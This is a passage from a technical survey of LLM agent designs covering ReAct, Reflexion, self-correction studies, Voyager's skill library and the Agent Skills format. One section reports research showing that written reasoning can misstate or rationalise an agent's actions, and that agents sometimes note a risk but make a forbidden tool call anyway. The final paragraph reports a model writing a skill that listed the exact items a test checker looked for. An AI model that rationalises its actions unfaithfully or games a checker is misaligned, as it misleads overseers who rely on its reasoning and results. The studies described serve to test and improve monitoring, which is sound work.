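| One example from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
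| Both examples from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

When both examples came from another task type, all four models failed almost completely. This could be partly because the examples lacked commands the task needed. ReAct's prompt doesn't list the commands, so the model learns them from the examples. An agent that had to heat something saw two examples of putting objects away, which contain no "heat" command. A further test avoided this problem by showing GPT-3.5 Instruct examples of putting one object away and having it put away two, which takes the same commands twice. Its success rate still fell from 52% to 9%, which is hard to explain unless the model was largely copying the examples' sequence of steps.

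The evidence against the thoughts themselves is weaker. Moving them all to the start helped the three GPT models, which suggests that interleaving thoughts with actions isn't essential. But the examples still contained a plan before the first action, so the change didn't remove reasoning. Replacing the thoughts with a stock phrase made little difference to the GPT-3.5 models and helped GPT-4, but it reduced Claude 3 Opus's successes by almost half.

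The baselines are also strangely low. GPT-4 solved 23% of the games with the original prompt, while Yao and colleagues had reported 78% for an older GPT-3 model. Claude 3 Haiku, which Verma and colleagues also tried, produced no correctly formed actions. The chat models may have had trouble continuing a transcript in this format. If so, some of the gains from rearranging the prompt may have come from a clearer format.

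A builder who still uses examples should match them to the task. If the task type isn't known in advance, one example of each type is a reasonable substitute. For the three models whose context could hold all six examples, this worked about as well as two matched examples.

The study doesn't cover models that act without examples. An agent given only a description of its tools has no solved episode in its prompt to copy, so the objection can't apply in its original form. The agent could still depend in a similar way on tasks in the model's training data. That would be harder to detect, because a builder can swap the examples in a prompt but usually can't see the training tasks.

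### ReAct in current agents

The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) describes ReAct's loop as canonical for agents that use tools through prompting alone. Developers now also train models to follow the loop, so the example episodes are no longer necessary. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes models that the company MiniMax trained first on trajectories in which thinking alternates with actions and observations, and then with reinforcement learning.

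In ReAct, a thought is a separate action, whereas in the MiniMax models everything the model writes in one call is a single action. That can include reasoning, a tool request and an instruction to tidy up the context. Any change to the context between calls counts as part of the environment, so the model needs no information about whether the agent program has kept the full history, cut it or rewritten it.

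Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once recommended a "think" tool that copied ReAct's thought more closely, giving the model a place to reason in the middle of a task. In most cases, Anthropic now recommends using the models' built-in thinking instead. According to its developer documentation page *Thinking*, current models determine when and how deeply to think, and can do so between tool calls. This is close to ReAct's sparse format, without the examples.

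But developers have much less access to these thoughts than to ReAct's. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning. Developers get a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newest models, an empty field with an encrypted copy of the reasoning. During a tool-using task, the agent program has to send that copy back unchanged with each tool result so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Developers still pay for all the hidden tokens. Some models also write short progress updates between tool calls, but these are separate from the reasoning and meant for the person watching the agent.

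Agents that think more before each action seem to use tools better. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) compares agents during and after training. Those that thought longer and made fewer tool calls succeeded in over 70% of their calls, while those that thought briefly and called often did much worse. The stronger models also thought longer, so the comparison doesn't show that making a weak model write more would fix its tool calls.

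### Whether the thoughts drive the actions

Yao and colleagues presented ReAct as an agent that people can inspect and correct. In one ALFWorld episode that had failed, the agent succeeded after a person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another. But the thoughts can also mislead a reader about what the agent will do. In another of their transcripts, just before buying the banana chips, the agent wrote that the product came in a pack of six and seemed good to buy. It then clicked on the pack of sixteen, which was correct.

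A reader might want a thought to agree with the action, and might also want the action to depend on the thought. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a paper on robot policies, calls these behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness. Anyone can check behavioural faithfulness by reading the transcript, but to establish mechanistic faithfulness, a researcher has to change something and see whether the action changes.

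Written reasoning clearly affected the agent's actions in an experiment by Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), reported in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. They used gpt-oss-20b, a model with openly available weights, as an agent that had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid, with four possible moves. In 396 cases they cut off the reasoning from one decision, attached it to the prompt for another, and made the model choose a move immediately. The model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the actual prompt. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice also usually changed its preferred move. This happened every time when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95.

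However, the text was a poor guide to when the agent had decided. Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and asked for a move. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the decisions where the text stated a choice, the preference had almost always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. In three other cases, the model walked into a wall that it correctly reported when asked separately.

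Some choices may be largely settled before any reasoning appears. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of two small reasoning models to predict whether they would call a tool. Before the first word of reasoning, the classifier scored above 0.9 on both benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

They then pushed the activations towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. A push derived from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. The written reasoning often justified the new decision. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool could set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music. After the push, it reasoned its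 way to setting the volume to 100.

These findings are compatible with the grid results. Early in the model's reasoning on the grid, its eventual move had an average probability of only 0.35, compared with 0.25 for a random guess, so the model still had to work out a route. Deciding whether to use a tool is simpler, and a model may be able to do it from the prompt alone. I expect thoughts to be more informative about actions that take several steps to work out, but both studies used small models and narrow tasks.

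A thought may affect an action without fixing its details. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes a test that kept the reasoning before a tool call the same while the model wrote the rest sixteen times. The resulting calls differed in purpose, as judged by another language model. Approving a thought therefore does not guarantee which call will follow.

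The agent program should therefore run safety checks on the action itself before carrying it out. A thought can contain the right warning without stopping the agent. *Mind the GAP* (2026) introduces a measure for cases in which a model mentions a risk in its reasoning but makes the forbidden tool call anyway. The measure needs access to the reasoning, and it searches for set phrases, so it misses risks worded in other ways.

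If the model's thoughts are visible in full, a builder can test a suspicious one by editing it and running the same step several times with each version. If the actions stay the same, the thought probably didn't cause them. If the model returns its reasoning encrypted or summarised, the builder can't run this test and has to rely on the record of actions and observations.

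## Learning from failed attempts with Reflexion

A ReAct agent begins every attempt from the same prompt, so it may well repeat the mistake that made it fail. Reflexion adds notes on earlier failures to the context of the next attempt.

### The loop

Shinn and colleagues describe three components of Reflexion. The *actor* chooses the actions. It can be a ReAct agent or a model that reasons in writing and then answers. The *evaluator* judges the finished attempt. The *self-reflection model* reads the trajectory, the verdict and any earlier notes, and writes a new note, called a reflection. One language model with different prompts can serve as all three.

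```
memory = empty
repeat until the evaluator accepts or the attempts run out:
    trajectory = actor(task, memory)
    verdict = evaluator(trajectory)
    if verdict is "failed":
        note = reflect(trajectory, verdict, memory)
        memory = the most recent notes, up to the limit
        reset the environment
```

Reflexion keeps at most three notes for ALFWorld and HotpotQA and one for programming. The reset between attempts clears the actor's context, so only the notes carry over.

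The evaluator depends on the task. For HotpotQA, it compares the agent's answer with the stored one. ALFWorld only signals when a task is complete, so Shinn and colleagues wrote a rule for giving up. An attempt fails if the agent gets the same response to the same action more than three times in a row, or takes more than 30 actions. They also tried having a language model judge the attempt. For programming, the model writes up to six unit tests that compare its program's outputs on chosen inputs with the expected outputs.

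### The mug and the desk lamp

In one ALFWorld game, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp.

1. The agent plans to find a mug first and a lamp second. It searches the drawers and then desk 1, which has both a mug and a desk lamp on it. It takes the mug.
2. It overlooks the lamp and writes that it now has to find one. It tries to go to desk 1, where it already is, and the game returns "Nothing happens". It moves on to desk 2.
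3. Desk 2 has no lamp, but the agent writes that it has found one. It tries twice to use the lamp from desk 1, and nothing happens. The attempt fails.
4. The reflection blames the order of the search, and says the agent should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also records that the lamp is on desk 1 and plans to go there first.
5. On the second attempt, the agent goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

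The agent was wrong to blame the order for its failure, since it took the mug first again when it succeeded. The useful part of the note was the lamp's location, because the game restarts with every object in the same place. In another room, the same note would be useless or misleading.

### Policy optimisation without gradients

Shinn and colleagues call this a form of policy optimisation, because they count the notes as part of the policy. If h is the history of the current attempt, m the notes and θ the model's weights, the policy is

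π(a | h, m; θ)

Ordinary training changes the model's weights θ, while Reflexion changes only the memory m. The history h is the same at the start of both attempts, but on the second, the note in m makes "go to desk 1" much more probable than "go to drawer 1".

Shinn and colleagues' description of a reflection as a "semantic" gradient signal is an analogy. A gradient gives the direction in which to change each weight to raise the expected return, but nothing in the loop computes how a change in the text would affect the return. The self-reflection model has to work out from the transcript which actions caused the result (credit assignment), and it can get this wrong, as it did with the mug.

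Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that Reflexion does not guarantee improvement. The loop never checks that a new note is better than the old ones. When the memory is full, the oldest note drops out even if it was the most useful.

### The results from 2023

The programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP contain short problems with hidden tests, and the score is the share of final programs that pass. The ALFWorld figures are cumulative, so a game counts as solved if any of up to 12 attempts solved it.

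| Test | Model | Without reflection | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 games | GPT-3 | about 75% | 97% (130 games) |
| HotpotQA, 100 questions, ReAct actor | GPT-4 | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval, Python | GPT-4 | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| MBPP, Python | GPT-4 | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| MBPP, Rust | GPT-4 | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| LeetCode, 40 hard problems | GPT-4 | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| HumanEval, Python | StarChat-beta | 26% | 26% |

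StarChat-beta, a much weaker model than GPT-4, gained nothing. Shinn and colleagues conclude that only stronger models can specify useful corrections.

Reflexion also failed to help on WebShop. Shinn and colleagues tried it on 100 shopping instructions and stopped after four attempts, because the scores weren't improving and the reflections weren't useful. They suggest the shop's search engine requires more varied queries than the agent tried. In Zhou and colleagues' small WebShop test, Reflexion barely beat repeated ReAct attempts.

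### When the evaluator is wrong

Shinn and colleagues attribute the loss on MBPP in Python to the tests the model wrote for itself. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The loop stops as soon as a program passes, so the agent submits these wrong programs without trying to repair them.

Wrong programs passing the tests can't be the whole explanation. If a wrong program passes on the first attempt, the agent submits what GPT-4 would have submitted anyway, so the error can't lower its score below the baseline. The false acceptance rate was also 16% on MBPP in Rust, where Reflexion helped. Unless the three-point loss is noise, the agent must have replaced some correct programs with wrong ones.

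It had plenty of chances to do so. On MBPP in Python, 59% of the programs that *failed* their own tests were in fact correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval. Let w be the share of rejected programs that really are wrong. Suppose that a revision repairs a fraction f of those and breaks a fraction b of the correct ones. Revising then helps only if

w × f > (1 − w) × b

Suppose revision fixes half of the wrong programs it is given (f = 0.5) and breaks 40% of the correct ones (b = 0.4). On HumanEval, where 60% of rejected programs are actually wrong (w = 0.60), revision would repair 30% of the rejected programs and break 16%. On MBPP in Python, where w is 0.41, it would repair about 21% and break about 24%. An agent with the same revising skill would therefore gain on HumanEval, lose on MBPP in Python, and gain slightly on MBPP in Rust, where w is 0.49.

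Shinn and colleagues also removed the tests and the reflections separately, using GPT-4 on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems in Rust.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 60% |
| Reflections, no tests | 52% |
| Tests, no reflections | 60% |
| Both | 68% |

Without tests, the agent couldn't determine when to stop and damaged programs that already worked. With tests but no reflections, it received the error messages but made fixes that didn't address them. Each difference of eight percentage points represents only four problems, so the ablation is suggestive at best.

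### Can a model correct itself without outside feedback?

On HotpotQA, Reflexion, like LATS, relied on the stored correct answer to know when to retry, which a deployed agent can't do. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested how much this matters. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. They used the correct answer to decide when to stop in one version, and left the model to decide whether to keep its answer in the other. The tests covered school mathematics problems from GSM8K, multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, and HotpotQA questions, which the models answered from memory.

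| Model and method | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9% | 75.8% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5, correct answer decides when to stop | 84.3% | 89.7% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5, two rounds without it | 74.7% | 41.8% | 25% |
| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5% | 82.0% | 49% |
| GPT-4, correct answer decides when to stop | 97.5% | 85.5% | 59% |
| GPT-4, two rounds without it | 89.0% | 80.0% | 43% |

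Every score rose when the correct answer was available and fell when it wasn't. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was right. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer on GSM8K, it was more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

Much of the gain may require no self-correction. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so if GPT-3.5 had guessed twice among the four options it hadn't tried, it would have fixed half of its errors and reached 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it achieved by reviewing its answers.

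Huang and colleagues raise two other problems with such comparisons. First, a method that calls the model several times should be compared with other uses of the same number of calls. In multi-agent debate, copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a simple majority vote scored 88.2%. Second, the request for a revision may contain instructions that the first prompt lacked. In an earlier study, a model had to write a text using a list of concepts, but only the feedback step made clear that it had to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues put this requirement in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction then reduced the figure to 75.1%.

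The criticism applies to some of Reflexion's results more than others. In ALFWorld, the rule for giving up on an attempt used no stored answer, and the agent could learn from the game's responses. In programming, running the tests gives real information, although the model chose the expected outputs. Huang and colleagues recommend using this kind of external feedback where it exists.

Reflections may have helped even on HotpotQA. Shinn and colleagues let baseline agents retry with the same verdicts, but these agents solved none of the questions they had first failed. In another test, where agents received the relevant articles with each question, an agent that used reflections scored eight points higher than one that only reread its last attempt. But since the evaluator required an exact match, some gains could have come from rewording an answer that was already right.

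One reply to Huang and colleagues is that models can catch some errors while they are still reasoning. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in the written reasoning of several open-weight models and let them continue. The models, including some without special training in long reasoning, often corrected the mistakes without outside feedback. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' result, because a planted error may clash with the text around it, while a model's own error often comes from a misunderstanding that is still there when it reviews the answer.

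*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested six frozen models on 250 smart-home requests that involved several devices, and found no clear benefit from reflection. In its version of Reflexion, the agent reflects during a single episode, whenever a language model acting as the evaluator finds a problem such as a repeated error. Five of the six models scored slightly lower with this method than with a plain prompt, and one scored slightly higher, but all the differences were within the 6.2-point margin of error. This version never retries a failed task from the start, as the original loop does, so the result is only weak evidence about the original.

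### Training the model to reflect

Several groups have responded by training the model's weights, usually on tasks where a program can check the result. The simplest approach uses reflection only to produce training data. *Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trained an agent on its own successful attempts at ALFWorld tasks, which raised its success rate on new games from 8.9% to 37.3%. A second model, the reflector, then corrected the failed attempts, and adding the corrections that worked to the training data raised the rate by another 14.1 points. The trained agent acts without the reflector, so it needs no feedback about success when in use.

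In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) train a model to write better reflections. When the model fails a task, it writes a reflection and tries again. If the second try succeeds, the training rewards only the tokens in the reflection, not those in the answer. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several outputs for the same prompt and makes the rewarded tokens more probable.

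Bensal and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 31.7% of puzzles on the first try and 38.0% within two tries. After training, it solved 41.6% and 50.3%. Most of the improvement was on the first try, before the model had reflected. The researchers suggest that learning to reflect improves reasoning in general. They didn't test a second try without a reflection, so their results can't show how much of the gain on the second try came from the reflection and how much from having another chance.

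*R³L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses reflection to find better trajectories during training. Half of the attempts at each task are ordinary. The model then diagnoses each ordinary attempt, identifies the turn where it went wrong, and retries from that turn with the diagnosis in its context. Shi and colleagues delete the diagnosis from the training text, so the model has to learn the corrected action without it. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the retry beat the original attempt 73.9% of the time on ALFWorld and 36.5% of the time on WebShop.

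An ablation with a smaller model gives a better idea of what reflection contributed. The method used the same number of attempts as GRPO.

| Method, 1.5-billion-parameter model | ALFWorld reward | WebShop reward |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.720 | 0.614 |
| R³L without reflection | 0.894 | 0.628 |
| R³L | 0.928 | 0.663 |

On ALFWorld, most of the gain came from another part of the method, which gives successful attempts more weight in training. Reflection mattered more on WebShop.

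Training on explanations can work even when the training never directly rewards an action. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B attempt software repairs and explain each attempt afterwards, then trained it only on the explanations. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real repair tasks it hadn't trained on, rose from 44.2% to 49.2%. GRPO reached 48.0%, solving six fewer tasks. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the paper reports a rise from 23.9% to 26.8% in its abstract but to 29.0% in its results. The agent had no stored notes in these tests, so any lesson must have been in its weights.

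Light and colleagues also report that the method can work on tasks the model has never solved. They chose two tasks that the original model had failed in all 64 attempts, and after training on each, it succeeded in 1.75% and 3.29% of attempts. This is weak evidence, because a model with a true success rate of 3.29% would still fail 64 times in a row about 12% of the time.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, train an agent over a whole series of attempts. Their method, LaMer, lets the agent try a task up to three times and write a reflection after each failure. An early attempt earns credit for later success. If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the returns of the three attempts, the first attempt's total is

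G = g₁ + γg₂ + γ²g₃

with γ = 0.6 by default. If only the third attempt succeeds, with a return of 1, the first still earns 0.36. An agent can therefore benefit from using its first attempt to gather information, even if it fails. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, apply a similar idea to agents that answer questions by searching. They report relative gains of 9.2% to 19.3% over other trained agents on eight benchmarks.

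### Keeping more than three notes

An agent with a longer context than Reflexion had in 2023 can keep every reflection from a series of attempts, as in *MAGE* (2026). But keeping more text doesn't always help. Jiang and colleagues trained LaMer with three kinds of memory and measured success within three attempts.

| Memory carried between attempts | Sokoban | Minesweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
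| Full trajectories | 34.8% | 69.5% | 89.3% |
| Reflections | 56.4% | 80.5% | 92.8% |
| Both | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

Reflections alone did best in all three environments. Jiang and colleagues think this is because they are shorter and more focused.

Other designs carry lessons from one task to the next. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) describes two earlier ones. One retrieves successful trajectories from similar tasks and shows them to the agent as examples. The other extracts a list of general "insights" from pairs of past attempts and maintains it with a voting procedure. Voyager stores working programs instead of advice.

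A large store of lessons can also be used to train a model. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran nine models in 557 simulated tool environments with deliberate faults such as service errors. They compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, and a model turned the differences into 1,170 written rules for recovering from mistakes. They then used the rules to generate good trajectories, removed the rules from the text and trained Qwen3-8B on the result. The trained agent outperformed earlier reflection methods on five tool-use benchmarks. However, training loses one advantage of storing lessons as text, which is that people can read and edit them.

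### A check for real learning

A rising cumulative score doesn't show that an agent is learning. If an agent has a probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an agent has a 25% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has about a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts, the same as Reflexion's ALFWorld score. A fair test therefore compares Reflexion with an agent that keeps no notes but gets the same number of attempts and the same evaluator.

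Shinn and colleagues compared agents with and without reflections on ALFWorld. The agent without reflections stopped improving between its sixth and seventh attempts, while the one with reflections kept solving new games. Some games were probably so hard for the plain agent that more attempts made little difference. The comparison is good evidence that reflections helped GPT-3 on those games, though the agent with reflections also used more model calls.

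Jiang and colleagues ran the same kind of test with Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025. Each cell gives the success rates after one attempt and within three attempts.

| Agent | Sokoban | Minesweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, frozen | 7.2% → 12.5% | 6.3% → 10.9% | 3.1% → 4.5% |
| Reflexion, frozen | 6.4% → 12.1% | 5.5% → 9.8% | 2.7% → 3.5% |
| Best agent trained on single attempts | 41.6% → 44.1% | 52.0% → 55.1% | 73.4% → 75.2% |
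| LaMer | 42.4% → 55.9% | 44.1% → 74.4% | 67.8% → 89.1% |

With frozen weights, Reflexion's notes helped no more than another attempt without them. A stronger frozen model might do better. LaMer's later attempts helped far more, although part of that gain may come from its attempts being more varied, which helps with or without notes.

Even with equal attempts, success on a repeated task doesn't show whether the agent learned a general lesson or remembered a location, such as the lamp on desk 1, so the agent has to be tested on new tasks. Shalev and colleagues gave an agent one chance at each task in a batch of three or five. A second model, the reflector, then read the trajectories and rewrote the agent's instructions for the next batch, which contained different tasks. They used Qwen2.5-7B for both models and trained the reflector with GRPO on four of ALFWorld's six task types. The table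 gives success rates on the other two types with batches of three.

| Instructions | Cool an object and put it away | Put two objects away |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Written by the untrained reflector | 42.4% | 34.6% |
| Written by the trained reflector | 49.2% | 42.5% |

Even an untrained model could extract lessons that worked on new tasks, and training improved those lessons. However, each reflector wrote ten prompts per run, and Shalev and colleagues reported the best prompt's score on the same tasks they used to choose it. This favours both reflectors over the starting prompt, which was not selected this way. With batches of five, the untrained reflector's best prompt for the two-object tasks scored only 28.3%, about the same as the starting prompt. A builder who repeats the test should choose the prompt on one set of tasks and test it on another.

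## Building a library of skills as Voyager does

Because Voyager stores programs instead of advice, each new program can call earlier ones. The model doesn't have to work out the same steps twice, but a mistake in one program can affect every program that calls it.

### The loop

In Voyager, Wang and colleagues combine a curriculum that proposes tasks, a loop that writes and repairs code, and the library itself.

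```
library = empty
repeat:
    task = propose(state, completed tasks, failed tasks)
    repeat up to 4 times, until success:
        skills = the 5 closest matches in the library
        program = write(task, state, skills, last program,
                        feedback, errors, critique)
        state, feedback, errors = run(program)
        success, critique = check(task, state)
    if success: add the program to the library
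    otherwise: add the task to the failed tasks
```

Voyager uses an automatic curriculum to choose each task to suit what the agent can already do. It prompts GPT-4 with the overall goal of discovering "as many diverse things as possible", the agent's inventory and surroundings, and lists of completed and failed tasks. The prompt instructs GPT-4 to propose a task that is new but not too hard, in a short form such as "Mine [quantity] [block]". It excludes building, placing, planting and trading because the agent can't see the screen to confirm that such tasks succeeded.

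GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function for the task. Its prompt includes ready-made functions such as `mineBlock` and `craftItem`, and five skills from the library. When the program runs, the game might report that the agent needs seven more iron ingots, or the interpreter might return an error because the program asked for an item that doesn't exist. A separate GPT-4 call reads the task and the agent's final state, decides whether the task succeeded, and suggests a correction if it didn't. After four failed rounds the agent moves on, though the curriculum can propose the task again later.

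Voyager stores each successful program as a skill. GPT-3.5 describes the program in at most six sentences, and another model turns the description into an embedding, a vector like those used to match plan steps to legal actions in VirtualHome. For a new task, GPT-3.5 writes general advice on how to do it. Voyager embeds this advice together with the game's feedback and retrieves the five skills with the closest vectors. In a test of 309 retrievals, the right skill ranked first 80.2% of the time and in the top five 96.5% of the time.

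### One skill from proposal to reuse

Wang and colleagues use a function called `mineCobblestone` as an example in one of their prompts. Its path through the library could look like this:

1. The library already has a skill called `craftWoodenPickaxe`. The curriculum proposes "Mine 8 cobblestone".
2. GPT-4 writes a program that walks to some stone and mines it by hand. In Minecraft this yields nothing, so the inventory has no cobblestone. The checker rejects the attempt and suggests using a pickaxe.
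3. In the second version, the program looks for a wooden pickaxe in the inventory and calls `craftWoodenPickaxe` if there isn't one. It then equips the pickaxe, explores until there is stone within 32 blocks, and mines eight blocks.
4. The checker finds eight cobblestones in the inventory and accepts the program. GPT-3.5 describes it, and the agent stores it.
5. Later, the curriculum proposes crafting a furnace, which takes eight cobblestones. The search returns `mineCobblestone`, and GPT-4 calls it from a new program, `craftFurnace`.

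One skill that Voyager stored smelts five pieces of raw iron and calls `craftFurnace` if the agent has no furnace. A single call can therefore run four programs, from the one for smelting down to the one for the pickaxe, while the model writes only the newest.

### The results from 2023

Wang and colleagues adapted ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT to Minecraft as baselines. AutoGPT is a program that splits a goal into subgoals and works through them. They ran each agent three times, with up to 160 rounds of prompting per run. The table gives the average number of rounds each agent took to make its first tool of each material.

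| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |
| Voyager without the library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| ReAct and Reflexion | never | never | never | never |

Voyager obtained 63 different items on average, 3.3 times as many as AutoGPT, the best baseline. Voyager found 63, 58 and 67 items in its three runs, while AutoGPT found 11, 22 and 25. ReAct never found more than four, and Reflexion found five each time.

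Voyager's lead over the baselines is clear even with three runs, but it is unclear whether the library helps it make tools. Iron tools took 21 rounds with the library and 29 without it, but these figures varied by 7 and 11 rounds respectively, so the difference could be due to chance. Stone tools took slightly longer with the library, and only one run produced a diamond tool.

A test in a new world gives better evidence that the library helps. The agents started with an empty inventory and had up to 50 rounds for each of four tasks that Voyager hadn't practised. Each table cell shows the average number of rounds and the number of successful runs.

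| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 19 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) |
| Voyager without the library | 36 (2 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) | none | 30 (2 of 3) |
| AutoGPT | none | none | none | none |

The library made Voyager faster on all four tasks and raised AutoGPT's successes from zero to four in twelve runs. But Voyager succeeded in eleven of twelve runs without the library, so for Voyager it mainly saved time.

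Other parts of the design had more effect on how many different items the agent found. When Wang and colleagues replaced the curriculum with random tasks, it found 93% fewer. The random tasks came from a list of 101 items that Voyager had obtained, so the agent might have to make a diamond sword before it had any wood. GPT-4's curriculum also beat a fixed list of ten tasks leading to a diamond, although such a list was unlikely to produce many different items.

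When the model no longer checked whether a task had succeeded, the agent obtained 73% fewer items. Some of that drop was probably due to wasted time, because the agent spent all four rounds on every task, even if its first program had worked, so 160 rounds covered only 40 tasks. The agent also obtained 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did.

Voyager has a much easier job than a human player. Its `mineBlock` function finds a block, walks to it and collects it, and an agent that dies comes back nearby with its inventory intact. Wang and colleagues therefore don't compare Voyager with agents that read pixels and press keys. Voyager mostly had to learn the order of crafting steps, which people have written about at length.

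The comparison with ReAct and Reflexion is also less informative than it looks. Both methods were built for text tasks, and here their only instruction was to explore the world and get as many items as possible. They had no curriculum, which was the most important part of Voyager in the ablations. Their failure shows that this goal is too vague to act on directly, but it is weak evidence of how their loops would perform with a list of sensible tasks.

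### The Agent Skills format

Many current agents store skills as written instructions, with or without code. A definition that covers both forms comes from Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field. They define a skill as

S = (C, π, T, R)

where C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the policy it follows, T is the condition for stopping, and R is the interface for calling it, such as a name and parameters. In `mineCobblestone`, π is the code, T is the end of the function, and R is its name. Voyager has no explicit C. It relies on the search to return the skill at the right time and on GPT-4 to decide whether to use it.

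Anthropic introduced a common file format, Agent Skills, in October 2025. Each skill is a folder:

```
flood-risk/
    SKILL.md       name, one-line description, instructions
    scripts/       optional programs
    references/    optional documents
```

The agent reads the short descriptions first and opens a skill's full instructions only when its description seems relevant. The descriptions therefore serve the same purpose as Voyager's embeddings, except that the model chooses the skill itself. Any agent program that supports the format can use the same folder, and a person can edit it.

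The format spread quickly. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million public skills, though the same skill can appear in more than one of its sources. In a sample of about 767,000, 60% consisted of the `SKILL.md` file alone. So most skills in this format are closer to a manual than to Voyager's programs, and the model still has to carry out the instructions correctly.

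### Do self-written skills help?

Jiang and colleagues report that on SkillsBench, skills written by people raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills that models wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. Both figures match the February 2026 version of the benchmark paper, which used 84 tasks in areas such as finance, health care and software, and checked the results with programs rather than language models.

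The loss of 1.3 points is an average over five models, and most of it came from GPT-5.2, which lost 5.6 points. The other four lost 0.3 on average, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, gained 1.4. The models also had no earlier attempts to learn from, because the prompt told them to write down useful procedures just before they started the task. *CoEvoSkills* (2026), which replicates this condition, notes that it involves no external verification.

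Li and colleagues have since changed the test and found much larger losses. In the new test, one session writes the skills without solving the task, and a fresh session uses them. The table shows success rates on 87 tasks for three commercial agent programs.

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
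| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The losses of 8.1 to 11.5 points replace the earlier figure of 1.3, but they are not evidence that models became worse at writing skills, because the models, the procedure and some of the tasks changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compared the current set with an earlier one of 86 tasks and found only 79 tasks in common, some of which had new instructions or skills.

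The losses also reflect factors other than the quality of the skills. Li and colleagues read a small sample of runs, chosen for their extreme results. In ten of twelve runs from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned its skills, so their content can't have affected the outcome. In a Claude Code run, the agent used up its attempt writing the skill before it had produced an answer.

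Some skills did harm. On a task about the mass of a scanned object, the self-written skill contained a warning that the measurements were in millimetres and a script to convert them. Both agents that used the skill ran the script without checking it and gave a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill contained the opposite warning. The clearest success was no better evidence for reuse, because the model wrote that skill with access to the test environment and listed the exact items the checker would look for.

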